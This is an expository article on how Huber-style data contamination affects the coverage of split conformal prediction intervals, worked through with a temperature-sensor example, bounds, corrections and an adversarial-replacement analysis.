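# Huber contamination and the validity of prediction intervals

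## Prediction intervals and Huber's contamination model

A prediction interval is a range, computed from past data, that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% prediction interval of 14 to 19 degrees for tomorrow's noon temperature. The forecaster is assuming that the past data and the future observation come from the same source. Huber's contamination model, named after the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, describes one way this assumption can fail. In the model, most of the data come from the distribution the forecaster cares about, but a fraction ε comes from another, unknown distribution. The actual probability that the interval contains the future observation then depends on where the observations from the unknown distribution lie in the data and on which future observations the interval has to cover.

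### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is for a single outcome that has not happened yet, whereas a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average of a population. For 1,000 normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of one degree, a 90% confidence interval for the average extends about 0.05 degrees to either side of the sample mean, and a 90% prediction interval for the next reading extends about 1.6 degrees. With a hundred times as many readings, the confidence interval becomes ten times shorter, but the prediction interval stays almost the same length because more data do not make the next reading any less variable.

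Prediction intervals are also easier to check in practice than confidence intervals. Once the next reading arrives, anyone can see whether it fell inside the prediction interval, provided that the reading itself is sound. A confidence interval can miss the population average without anyone noticing, because nobody observes that average.

In most applications the forecaster knows something about each new case in advance. Write X for this information (the hour, the season, readings from nearby stations) and Y for the outcome. The forecaster wants an interval C(X) such that

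Pr(Y lies in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the miscoverage level, the permitted probability of a miss; α = 0.1 gives a 90% interval. Statisticians call this property marginal coverage, because the probability is an average over both the data that went into the interval and the new case. If the outcome is a category instead of a number, C(X) is a list of labels and the requirement stays the same.

The traditional way to build such an interval is to assume a distribution for the errors, usually the normal, and calculate the width from it. If the assumption is wrong, the interval's stated probability is wrong too. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption. It turns the output of any predictive model into sets with marginal coverage, whatever the distribution of the data and however few the observations (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

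### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a model f to the training data. Any method will do, from a straight line to a neural network.
2. Take n further observations that played no part in the fitting. These form the calibration set. For each of them compute a score, a number that is larger the worse the outcome fits the prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error |Y − f(X)|.
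3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and pick the one of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q. With a different score, report every value of y whose score is at most q.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the product 1,001 × 0.9 is 900.9, which rounds up to k = 901. If the 901st smallest error in the calibration set is 2.3 degrees, every forecast gets a margin of 2.3 degrees, and 99 of the 1,000 calibration points have errors beyond it. A 90% interval of finite length requires at least nine calibration points. With eight, k is 9, but there is no ninth smallest error, so the method returns the whole number line.

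The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. Suppose that no two of the n + 1 scores, the n calibration scores and the new one, are equal. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration points, it differs from them only in its order of arrival, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval covers the outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than q, meaning that its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. This has probability k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, which adds less than one, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). In the example it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Using the score of rank 900, the plain 90th percentile of the calibration errors, would have given 900/1,001, slightly below the 90% target. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds.

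This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors on the calibration set, which make the intervals long. The argument does require the calibration data to be separate from the training data. A model trained on the calibration points would tend to fit them better than new points, so its calibration errors would be too small, and so would q.

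The argument relies on a symmetry between the new case and the calibration points called exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the n + 1 points does not depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite collection, even though they are not independent, since each draw changes what remains. Exchangeability therefore does not require independence, but it does require every point, including the new one, to have the same distribution.

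Marginal coverage is a weaker property than it may sound, which matters once contamination enters. It averages over calibration sets, but a forecaster has only one calibration set and therefore one q, whose true coverage may be above or below 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) puts the typical range at 88% to 92% for 1,000 calibration points.

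Marginal coverage averages over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which group A makes up 90% of the people and group B the other 10%. Prediction sets that always cover the outcome for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% marginal coverage. The same arithmetic applies to contaminated data, with faulty observations in place of group B, except that the forecaster no longer knows which observations are faulty.

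### Huber's model and the problem it answered

The contamination model comes from estimation theory and is several decades older than conformal prediction. Classical statistics derived its best procedures by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution exactly. Practitioners knew that real errors do not, but mostly assumed that small departures would do little harm. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002), Huber credits Tukey with recognising, in a 1960 paper, how badly some standard procedures perform under departures that look negligible.

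In Tukey's example, most observations come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a fraction ε come from a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation 3. At ε = 0.1 the variance of a single observation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, nearly double the uncontaminated value, although few of the extra errors are large enough to look suspicious. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that the sample mean is then only about 70% efficient, while an average that discards the most extreme 6% of observations at each end stays above 95% for every ε up to 0.1. Measures of spread are even more sensitive to contamination. For strictly normal data the standard deviation is more efficient than the mean absolute deviation, but a contamination fraction of 0.0018 is enough to reverse the order.

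Huber turned this observation into a general model in 1964. In the notation used from here on, the data come from the contaminated law

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

In Huber's contamination model, each observation independently comes from the clean law P, the distribution of interest, with probability 1 − ε and from the contaminating law Q with probability ε, the contamination fraction. The number of contaminated observations is therefore random. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 observations, it averages 50 and usually falls between about 36 and 64. The analyst does not see which law produced each observation. Because the choice between P and Q does not depend on the data, the model is milder than one in which an adversary inspects the sample and chooses which points to corrupt.

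Huber's own problem was to estimate the centre of a normal distribution P from such data. He looked for the estimator with the smallest large-sample variance under the worst possible Q. The solution is a compromise between the mean and the median. It penalises the squares of small deviations from the centre, as least squares does, but beyond a cut-off the penalty grows only in proportion to the deviation, so no single observation can pull the estimate far. The cut-off depends on ε. With no contamination the estimator is the mean, and as ε approaches one it becomes the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards Huber's paper as the founding work of a stability theory for statistical procedures, because it gave the first general mathematical definition of what it means for a model to be approximately right.

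Huber's model leaves Q open because gross errors have no common distribution. Hampel's 1973 survey lists their sources as measurement blunders, misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes, and the accidental measurement of a member of another population. Gross errors are also too rare in any one data set for an analyst to estimate their distribution well, and some look like good observations. They are still common enough to matter. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found gross errors in 8% to 12% of the values, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and a further 2% suspected ones. Hampel considered 5% to 10% wrong values normal for a data set. An analyst may therefore have a fair idea of ε but no idea of Q, and a guarantee that holds for every Q will hold for the actual one.

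Because Q is arbitrary, the data alone do not determine P. Suppose that one in ten of the recorded errors exceeds five degrees and that ε is 0.1. The clean law P may never produce such errors, so that all of them come from Q, or it may produce them regularly while Q consists of errors close to zero. Both explanations fit the same contaminated law, so more data from it cannot distinguish them.

For his main result, Huber avoided part of this difficulty by requiring Q to be symmetric about the same centre as P, so that contamination could make the centre harder to estimate but could not move it. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, observed that theoretical work usually assumed a symmetric distribution and estimated its centre, before he went on to consider asymmetric contamination. Symmetry does not solve the problem for prediction intervals, because an interval's length depends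 on how often errors of each size occur, and even a symmetric contaminating distribution can change those frequencies. Work on prediction intervals therefore generally leaves Q unrestricted and specifies whether the interval should cover future outcomes from P or from the mixture.

### Where contamination enters

Split conformal prediction uses training data, calibration data and a test point, which is the new case whose outcome the interval should cover. Contamination can affect any of the three. For example, a city runs a network of temperature sensors and uses a model to predict each reading from the hour, the season and the neighbouring stations. For working sensors, the errors of a well-fitted model are normal with a standard deviation of one degree. One reading in twenty comes from a damaged sensor and is about 20 degrees too high. The damage occurs at random, and the faulty readings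 are not flagged. P describes the working sensors, Q the damaged ones, and ε = 0.05. The city wants 90% intervals and has a calibration set large enough for chance variation in the margin q to be negligible. The table gives q and the resulting coverage, calculated from these assumptions, according to where the faulty readings occur.

| Faulty readings occur in | Test reading comes from | Margin q (degrees) | Coverage |
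|---|---|---|---|
| no data at all | a working sensor (P) | 1.64 | 90% |
| training data only | a working sensor (P) | 2.28 | 90% |
| calibration data only | a working sensor (P) | 1.94 | 94.7% |
| test data only | any sensor (mixture) | 1.64 | 85.5% |
| calibration and test data | any sensor (mixture) | 1.94 | 90% |

Faulty training data distort the model. One reading in twenty that is 20 degrees too high raises a least-squares prediction by a full degree. If technicians inspected the sensors before the city collected its calibration data, the calibration errors reveal the distortion and q grows to absorb it. Coverage stays at 90%, and the city pays in length. This holds for any Q, since the rank argument never required a good model. (Full conformal prediction, an older variant that refits the model for every candidate outcome, uses the same observations for training and calibration, so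 there contamination enters both at once.)

When the calibration set contains faulty readings, the interval's coverage depends on what the city wants to predict. An engineer who runs the database may want to predict the next record, whether or not the sensor is damaged. The test point then follows the mixture, and 90% of records fall inside their intervals. An official who issues heat warnings wants to predict the air temperature, which only a working sensor reports. The test point then follows P, and the same interval has 94.7% coverage. Every faulty reading falls outside its interval, so the 90% of records that fall inside all come from working sensors. Working sensors produce 95% of records, and 0.90/0.95 = 0.947.

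This particular fault lengthened the official's intervals and gave her more coverage than she asked for. If the damaged sensors had instead gone silent and the software had filled the gaps with the model's own forecasts, those records would have errors of zero, q would shrink, and coverage for working sensors would drop below 90%. Because Q is unrestricted, the official cannot tell in advance whether contamination will raise or lower coverage.

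When the calibration data are clean but 5% of the test readings come from damaged sensors, the interval has the right length for working sensors and covers 90% of their readings. It misses every reading from a damaged sensor, so coverage across all readings is only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. This counts as a failure only if the interval was meant to predict the readings of damaged sensors too.

Existing theory covers the engineer's case. Independent draws from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ are independent draws from a single distribution, so they are exchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, state the split conformal guarantee for independent data from any one distribution, which includes this mixture. The guarantee therefore holds under Huber contamination for every ε and every Q, as long as the test point is as likely to be contaminated as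 the calibration points are.

The official's case is the difficult one. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) study it in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*: the calibration data come from the mixture, the test point comes from P, and they examine the coverage of that test point, called clean coverage. If we knew which calibration points came from P, we could calibrate on those alone, since they are exchangeable with the test point. Without that knowledge, the rank argument fails because the n + 1 points are not exchangeable. Only the test point cannot be contaminated, so swapping it with a calibration point changes the joint distribution, and its score no longer has an equal chance of every rank. In the sensor network, a working sensor's score lands above rank 901 out of 1,001 about 5% of the time, compared with 10% under exchangeability.

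## Coverage when the calibration data are contaminated

When one calibration reading in twenty is faulty, the rank argument no longer guarantees that nominal 90% intervals cover 90% of readings from working sensors, but it still limits how far coverage can fall. If the faults occur independently, the intervals cover at least 89.47% of those readings, whatever values the damaged sensors record.

### The multiplicative bound

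To see why, imagine that the new case came from the contaminated law (1−ε)P + εQ, as the calibration points do. All n + 1 points would then be exchangeable, and the interval would miss the new outcome with probability at most α. The new case comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, independently of the calibration data. Write m_P for the probability of a miss when it comes from P, and m_Q for the probability when it comes from Q. Then

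(1 − ε) m_P + ε m_Q ≤ α.

Since m_Q cannot be negative, dropping it gives

m_P ≤ α/(1 − ε).

The official's test point always comes from P, so her miscoverage is m_P. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, m_P is at most 0.1/0.95 = 0.1053, so clean coverage is at least 0.8947. The worst case occurs when the 10% of records that fall outside their intervals all come from working sensors, which produce 95% of the records.

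Barber and colleagues proved this bound in an appendix to their paper. They call it multiplicative because contamination multiplies the limit on miscoverage by 1/(1−ε). The increase, αε/(1−ε), is proportional to α. For a 99% interval, 5% contamination raises the limit from 1% to only 1.05%. The bound holds for any fitted model, so faulty training data do not weaken it.

The same equation also gives an upper limit on clean coverage. Without ties, coverage of a new case from the mixture is exactly k/(n+1), which is close to 1 − α for a large calibration set. Clean coverage is highest when the interval misses every outcome from Q. It then equals (1−α)/(1−ε), or 100% if that ratio exceeds one.

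Both limits are attainable. In the earlier example, sensors that read 20 degrees too high produced the upper limit of 94.7%. The silent sensors, whose filled-in records have errors of zero, produce the lower limit. They shrink the margin q from 1.64 to 1.62 degrees, which reduces coverage of working sensors to 89.47%.

The table gives both limits for 90% intervals and a large calibration set. The last column shows the stricter miscoverage level that restores 90% clean coverage.

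| Contamination fraction ε | Lowest clean coverage | Highest clean coverage | Corrected level α(1−ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.9% | 90.9% | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 89.5% | 94.7% | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 88.9% | 100% | 0.090 |
| 0.20 | 87.5% | 100% | 0.080 |
| 0.50 | 80.0% | 100% | 0.050 |

Even when half the calibration data are contaminated, nominal 90% prediction intervals still cover clean test points with probability at least 80%. This lower bound falls to zero only when the contaminated fraction ε reaches 0.9.

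These coverage figures are averages over calibration sets. Contamination of 5% lowers the average by at most half a percentage point, while coverage typically varies by about two percentage points between sets of 1,000 calibration points.

### A proof that allows different kinds of fault

The derivation above assumes that every contaminated observation comes from the same Q. In practice one sensor may stick at a fixed value while another drifts. Barber and colleagues gave a proof that allows each calibration point its own contaminating law. For split conformal prediction it goes as follows:

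1. Label each calibration point clean or contaminated and hold the labels fixed. Let N be the number of clean calibration points. These N points and the test point are exchangeable with one another.
2. If the interval misses, the test score is among the largest. More precisely, at most α(n+1) of all n + 1 scores, counting the test score itself, are at least as large as the test score.
3. Discard the contaminated points. This can only lower the count, so at most α(n+1) of the N + 1 remaining scores are at least as large as the test score. By exchangeability, that happens with probability at most α(n+1)/(N+1).
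4. Average over N. The mean of (n+1)/(N+1) is (1 − ε^(n+1))/(1−ε), which is just below 1/(1−ε), and the bound follows.

Step 3 discards the contaminated points, so the calculation does not use their distributions. If the contamination fraction varies between points, for instance because older sensors fail more often, the bound uses the average fraction.

The theorem also covers full conformal prediction, provided the fitted model doesn't depend on the order of the data. For the jackknife+, a related method that refits the model with each observation left out in turn, miscoverage is at most 2α/(1−ε). The factor of two is present even with clean data, for which the jackknife+ guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α.

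The faults must still be independent across observations. Suppose a power failure occurs with probability 0.05 and makes the software replace every calibration reading with its forecast. Each reading still has a 5% chance of contamination. But after a power failure every calibration error is zero, so q is zero and the intervals have essentially zero coverage. Coverage averaged over both cases is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, below the lower bound of 89.47% for independent faults.

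### Correcting the miscoverage level

To guarantee clean coverage of 1 − α, the official can run the same procedure at the stricter level α(1−ε). The bound then gives a miscoverage of at most α(1−ε)/(1−ε) = α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the new level is 0.095. With 1,000 calibration points, she would use the score of rank 906 instead of 901.

She needs only an upper limit on ε, because overestimating ε just makes the level stricter. The correction changes the level only slightly when ε is small, but it is unnecessary if the faulty readings have large errors. In the network with readings 20 degrees too high, it would raise clean coverage from 94.7% to 95.3%, although she asked for only 90%.

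Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) showed in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* that no weaker correction works for every P and Q. For any level above α(1−ε), they constructed a clean distribution P and a contaminating distribution Q for which clean coverage stays below 1 − α once the calibration set is large enough. In their construction, the model always predicts zero, outcomes from P are standard normal, and outcomes from Q are all zero. The contaminated scores are therefore all zero, as they are for the silent sensors.

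If the analyst runs the procedure at level α′ on such data, clean coverage approaches 1 − α′/(1−ε) as the calibration set grows. This is below 1 − α whenever α′ exceeds α(1−ε). With ε = 0.05 and α′ = 0.097, coverage approaches 89.8%.

The result is asymptotic because in a finite sample several levels select the same rank. With 1,000 calibration points, levels of 0.095 and 0.0955 both select rank 906, so they are equally safe. Against zero-score contamination of 5%, rank 906 gives clean coverage of 90.01%, while rank 905 gives 89.90%, which is below 90%.

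Zhang and colleagues also tested the correction in simulations. The outcome was a smooth function of five inputs plus normal noise, with 5,000 training points, 5,000 calibration points and 10,000 clean test points. They replaced a fraction of the calibration outcomes, from 0 to 0.95 in 191 steps, with values that gave very low scores. For two of the three scores they tried, the replacement was the model's own prediction, and for the third it was the centre of an unusually wide predicted band. Without correction, coverage fell as contamination increased. With the level α(1−ε), mean coverage over 20 repetitions stayed between 89.7% and 90.4% for all three scores at every contamination fraction.

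The correction still worked with 95% of the calibration data contaminated. At ε = 0.95, only about 250 of the 5,000 calibration points are clean, and the corrected level is 0.005, which leaves 24 scores above q. All the contaminated scores are low, so these 24 come from the clean points and make up about a tenth of them. The simulation used the kind of contamination the correction is designed to handle exactly, so it confirms the formula but doesn't show how the method behaves under other faults.

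A cruder rule, included for comparison, subtracts the contamination fraction from the level, giving α − ε. At ε = 0.05 the level is 0.05, which for 1,000 calibration points selects rank 951 instead of 906. At ε = 0.1 the level is zero and the interval is infinitely long, and for larger ε the rule is undefined. The rule guards against a coverage loss of ε, but in Huber's model a 90% interval cannot lose that much coverage unless ε is at least 0.9.

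### Bounds that use the distance between the two laws

The multiplicative bound uses no information about Q. If contaminated observations resemble clean ones, coverage should change less than the bound allows. Clarkson and colleagues derived a bound that takes this into account.

Write F_P(x) for the probability that a score from P is at most x, and define F_Q(x) in the same way for Q. These are the distribution functions of the scores. For a given margin q, the interval covers a clean outcome with probability F_P(q) and a contaminated one with probability F_Q(q). For a new case from the mixture, the probability is

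(1 − ε)F_P(q) + εF_Q(q) = F_P(q) − ε[F_P(q) − F_Q(q)].

Averaged over calibration sets, the left-hand side is at least 1 − α. Rearranging gives

clean coverage ≥ 1 − α − ε × (average of F_Q(q) − F_P(q)).

The difference in brackets is at most D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two distribution functions at any x. The loss of coverage is therefore at most εD. The same steps applied to the upper bound of the conformal guarantee show that clean coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most εD + 1/(n+1).

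Suppose that 5% of the readings come from newer sensors whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees rather than 1 degree. The largest gap between the two distributions of absolute error is then about 0.051. The additive bound limits the loss of coverage to 0.05 × 0.051, or about a quarter of a percentage point, while the multiplicative bound allows a loss of half a percentage point. The actual loss for 90% intervals is about 0.16 percentage points, because the gap at q is smaller than the largest gap.

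If nothing is known about Q, D may be as large as one. The additive bound then guarantees coverage of only 1 − α − ε, which is 85% in the official's case, while the multiplicative bound guarantees 89.47%.

The two permitted losses are εD and αε/(1−ε), so the multiplicative bound is tighter exactly when

D > α/(1 − ε).

For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.105. Clarkson and colleagues print it as α/(1−α), which gives 0.111 and is correct only when ε = α. The error matters more at higher contamination. With ε = 0.4, the correct threshold is 0.167. For a gap of 0.13, the additive bound is then tighter, permitting a loss of 5.2 points compared with 6.7 for the multiplicative bound, but a reader using the printed threshold would choose the multiplicative bound.

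Their remark applies the same threshold to the average gap at q, with the sign reversed, but this comparison is unnecessary because contaminated coverage cannot exceed one and clean coverage cannot fall below 1 − α/(1−ε), so F_Q(q) − F_P(q) averages at most α/(1−ε). An analyst who knew that average would always get at least as good a bound from the additive form. The multiplicative bound improves only on the version with D, which may reflect a large gap far from q that does not affect coverage.

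Clarkson and colleagues offer a third bound, based on the squared Le Cam distance. If the scores have densities p and r under P and Q, this distance is

Δ = ½ ∫ (r − p)²/(p + r) dx,

which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that do not overlap. For ε up to one half and a large calibration set, the loss of coverage is at most √(2εΔα(1−α)). An analyst who knows nothing about Q can set Δ to one.

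The paper states that the Le Cam bound, √(2εα(1−α)), then improves on a loss of ε once ε reaches about α(1−α), or 0.09 for a 90% interval. This omits a factor of two, because the bound equals ε at ε = 2α(1−α) = 0.18. At ε = 0.1, the bound still allows a loss of 13.4 percentage points, more than the 10 points from ε alone.

The paper's condition for the upper limit on coverage to be below 100% is also wrong. When α = 0.1 and n is large, it would hold at every contamination fraction ε, but the correct condition is ε < α/(2(1−α)), which is about 0.056.

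When Q is unknown, Δ must be taken as 1, and the Le Cam bound then never gives a tighter guarantee against under-coverage than the multiplicative bound if α and ε are at most one half. The Le Cam bound can be tighter if the two laws are almost identical. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this requires Δ below about 0.003. Even the newer sensors, with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, have a Δ of about 0.0055, for which the Le Cam bound permits a coverage loss of 0.7 points.

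### Over-coverage and under-coverage

None of these bounds tells the official whether her intervals cover too much or too little. That depends on how often they contain the faulty readings. For a large calibration set,

(1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε × contaminated coverage = 1 − α.

If one of the two coverages is above 1 − α, the other is below it. Her 90% intervals therefore cover more than 90% of the readings from working sensors exactly when they cover fewer than 90% of the readings from faulty ones.

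Clarkson and colleagues use stochastic dominance to describe the direction of the effect. Scores from Q stochastically dominate scores from P if, for every x, they are at least as likely to exceed x. Then F_Q(x) ≤ F_P(x) everywhere, and the additive bound gives clean coverage of at least 1 − α for any contamination fraction. Contamination with larger errors preserves the guarantee but widens the intervals.

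Dominance is sufficient for over-coverage but not necessary, because coverage depends only on whether scores fall above or below q. Suppose half of the damaged sensors read 20 degrees too high and the other half stop reporting and have their readings replaced by forecast values. Their errors are then larger than those of working sensors in half the cases and smaller in the rest, so neither distribution dominates. The intervals contain half of the faulty readings, which is less than 90%, so clean coverage rises to (0.90 − 0.05 × 0.5)/0.95 = 92.1%.

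Clean coverage can exceed 1 − α by up to ε(1−α)/(1−ε), capped at 100% coverage, and can fall short by at most εα/(1−ε). For 90% intervals, the possible excess is nine times the possible shortfall. At ε = 0.05, they are 4.7 and 0.5 percentage points. Clarkson and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction has some built-in robustness to large outliers but no such guarantee for small ones. This is correct if the guarantee must be the full 1 − α, but under the multiplicative bound, the loss from small outliers is modest.

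Their regression simulation produced both undercoverage and overcoverage. The outcome was a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise, with standard deviation 1 for clean observations and σ₂ for contaminated ones. They fitted a linear regression to contaminated data, used absolute errors to calibrate prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90%, and measured coverage on 1,000 clean test points, repeating each setting 100 times. In one series they fixed ε at 0.2 and varied σ₂ from 0 to 5. Coverage of clean points was below 90% for small σ₂ and above 90% for large σ₂, crossing the target near σ₂ = 1, where clean and contaminated observations have the same distribution.

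The balance equation reproduces this pattern. The table gives values calculated for ε = 0.2, assuming a correctly fitted model and a large calibration set. In every row, 0.8 times the second column plus 0.2 times the third is 90%, up to rounding.

| Contaminating standard deviation σ₂ | Coverage of clean outcomes | Coverage of contaminated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87.6% | 99.8% |
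| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50.3% |

Clean coverage is almost as low at σ₂ = 0.5 as at zero, because once nearly all the contaminated outcomes lie inside the interval, shrinking their errors further has almost no effect on q. At larger values of σ₂, coverage climbs quickly towards 100%. In a second series, σ₂ was fixed at 3 and ε varied from 0 to 0.5. The contaminated scores then dominate the clean ones, so coverage never drops below the target, and by the same calculation it passes 99.9% at ε = 0.5.

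Clarkson and colleagues also looked for a condition that would guarantee under-coverage. They require F_Q(x) to exceed F_P(x) by at least 1/(ε(n+1)) at every x, which is a gap of at least 0.005 when n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2. No two distributions can satisfy this condition, because every distribution function approaches one as x increases, so the gap between any two shrinks to zero. They noticed that their normal example violates the condition for large x, and concluded that a smaller contaminating standard deviation is not enough to guarantee under-coverage. But the condition also fails for the distributions in the upper rows of the table, where clean coverage is clearly below 90%.

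The condition can be repaired by requiring a gap only at q, where it affects coverage. It is enough that F_Q(q) − F_P(q), averaged over calibration sets, exceeds 1/(ε(n+1)). At σ₂ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the average gap is about 0.12, far above the required 0.005. This requirement is still stricter than necessary, because the term 1/(n+1) only allows for rounding the rank k up to a whole number. With 999 calibration points and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is exactly 900, so no rounding is needed. If no two scores are equal, any positive average gap at q then puts clean coverage below 90%.

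## Random contamination and corruption chosen by an adversary

The lower limit of 89.47% on clean coverage assumes that faults occur at random, regardless of the readings' values, as in Huber's model. If someone with access to the city's database instead looks at the 1,000 calibration errors and chooses 50 to overwrite, the share of bad data is still 5%, but coverage of readings from working sensors can fall to 85.0%.

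### Other descriptions of corrupted data

The model most similar to Huber's fixes the number of contaminated points. Exactly k of n observations from P are chosen at random and replaced with arbitrary values. Zhang and colleagues found that their results on interval length carry over to this scheme. The terms due to contamination stay the same, and only the fluctuation caused by a random number of replacements disappears.

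The effect on coverage is just as small. When exactly 50 of the 1,000 calibration points are replaced, the proof for Huber's model shows that the probability of a miss is at most 100/951, so coverage is at least 89.48%.

The argument assumes only that the points to replace are chosen independently of the data. An adversary who controls only the replacement values can therefore do no more harm than random contamination, even after seeing every clean reading and making all 50 replacements identical.

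A total variation ball is a weaker restriction than Huber's. It allows the calibration data to come from any law R whose total variation distance from P is at most ε, which means that the probabilities of any event under R and P differ by at most ε. The ball contains every Huber mixture with contamination fraction ε, as well as other laws. A Huber mixture preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of every event's probability under P, whereas for other laws in the ball the lost probability can all come from one region, such as the largest errors.

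This can happen without an adversary. If sensors tend to fail in extreme heat, when the model's errors are also largest, and the software fills the gaps with forecasts, the faults will tend to remove large errors. For any margin q, the probabilities of covering a new point from R and one from P differ by at most ε. Coverage is at least 1 − α under R, so it is at least 1 − α − ε under P. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 85%, and coverage falls to it if the faults remove exactly the largest 5% of errors.

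The most pessimistic description is the adaptive adversary, who sees the finished calibration set before choosing up to k points and their new values.

### The one-sided mixture distance

Barber and colleagues measure how far a calibration point departs from the test law with a distance made for Huber's model. Let D be the law of a calibration point and P the law of the test point. The mixture distance is

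d_mix(D, P) = the smallest t ≥ 0 for which D = (1 − t)P + tQ for some distribution Q.

1 − t is the largest share of P that D contains. If D is a Huber mixture with fraction ε, the distance is at most ε. It can be smaller because Q may resemble P.

The mixture distance is at least the total variation distance, and it can be far larger. Suppose that test scores are uniform on [0, 1] and calibration scores are uniform on [δ, 1]. The two distributions differ most on the interval from 0 to δ, which has probability δ under the test distribution and zero under the calibration distribution, so the total variation distance is δ. But any mixture that gives the test distribution positive weight also gives that interval positive probability. The calibration distribution therefore cannot be such a mixture, and the mixture distance is 1, even for δ = 0.001.

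With the roles exchanged, the mixture distance is small. It equals δ, because calibration scores uniform on [0, 1] are a mixture of test scores uniform on [δ, 1], with share 1 − δ, and extra scores between 0 and δ. Adding foreign observations to the calibration data increases the distance only a little, but removing every observation of some kind raises it to its maximum, however rare that kind was.

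At a mixture distance of 1, the bound α/(1−ε) gives no guarantee, and coverage depends on which scores are missing. For example, with δ = 0.05 and 90% intervals from a large calibration set, deleting the smallest scores leaves calibration scores from 0.05 to 1, so the margin q is 0.905 and coverage rises to 90.5%. Deleting the largest leaves scores from 0 to 0.95, so q is 0.855 and coverage falls to 85.5%. The mixture distance is 1 in both cases, so it can't show whether a deletion is harmful.

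Barber and colleagues prove an additive bound for such cases, based on total variation. With independent data, the bound limits the coverage loss to about 2δ, or 9.75 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The factor of two arises because their proof swaps the test point with a calibration point, which changes the data in two places. When all calibration points have the same distribution, the shorter argument given for the total variation ball lowers the limit to δ. Unlike the multiplicative bound, their theorem also covers dependent data and models that treat recent observations differently from old ones.

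### Giving less weight to suspect data

The mixture distance can differ between calibration points. In the method of Barber and colleagues, an analyst who has some idea which points are less reliable can use that knowledge to assign each calibration point a weight w_i between 0 and 1. The margin q is the smallest value for which the scores up to q carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. This total includes a weight of 1 for the test point, whose score is set to infinity. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

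Write d_i for the mixture distance between calibration point i and the test point. If all points are independent, the theorem states that

Pr(miss) ≤ α/(1 − d̄), where d̄ = (w_1d_1 + … + w_nd_n)/(w_1 + … + w_n).

The weighted average d̄ takes the place of the contamination fraction ε. For the jackknife+ the numerator is again 2α.

The proof follows the unweighted one, with weights in place of counts. For fixed labels, the probability of a miss is at most α(W + 1)/(W_clean + 1), where W is the total weight of the calibration points and W_clean is the weight of those labelled clean. The proof then averages over the random labels. Barber and colleagues show that the mean of (W + 1)/(W_clean + 1) is at most W divided by the expected clean weight, which gives 1/(1 − d̄).

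Suppose that 500 of the city's calibration readings predate the installation of new sensors. Nobody knows how the old errors relate to the current ones, so the safe assumption is d_i = 1. The other 500 readings are clean. With equal weights, d̄ is 0.5 and the theorem guarantees only 80% coverage. Giving each old reading a weight of 0.1 reduces d̄ to 50/550, or 0.091, and raises the guarantee to 89.0%. A weight of zero raises it to 90% but discards half the data, so the margin varies more from one calibration set to another.

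Weighting makes little difference when the groups differ less. If the fault rate is 9% in older sensors and 1% in newer ones, with 500 readings from each, equal weights guarantee 89.47% coverage. Reducing the weight of the older sensors to 0.25 raises this to 89.73%. In either case, the analyst must fix the weights before seeing the scores. Giving readings less weight because their errors were large could narrow the intervals and reduce coverage, as an adversary would try to do.

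### An adversary who chooses which points to replace

We cannot average over random labels when the adversary is adaptive, but a counting argument still limits what he can do. Let S(r) be the r-th smallest clean calibration score, and let S′(r) be the r-th smallest score after he has replaced k points.

1. At most r − 1 clean scores are smaller than S(r).
2. Replacing k points can add at most k scores below that value, so at most r − 1 + k of the new scores are smaller than S(r).
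3. The new score of rank r + k is therefore at least S(r).

The same reasoning in the other direction gives S(r − k) ≤ S′(r) ≤ S(r + k) whenever those ranks exist, so replacing k points shifts the r-th smallest score by at most k ranks in the original ordering.

For 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the usual rank is 901. If the adversary can replace 50 points, the analyst should use rank 951, because that score is at least as large as the clean score of rank 901. Rank 950 guarantees coverage of only 900/1,001, or 89.91%, which is below the 90% target. The argument depends only on the ordering of the calibration scores, so it holds even if the adversary knows the test point in advance.

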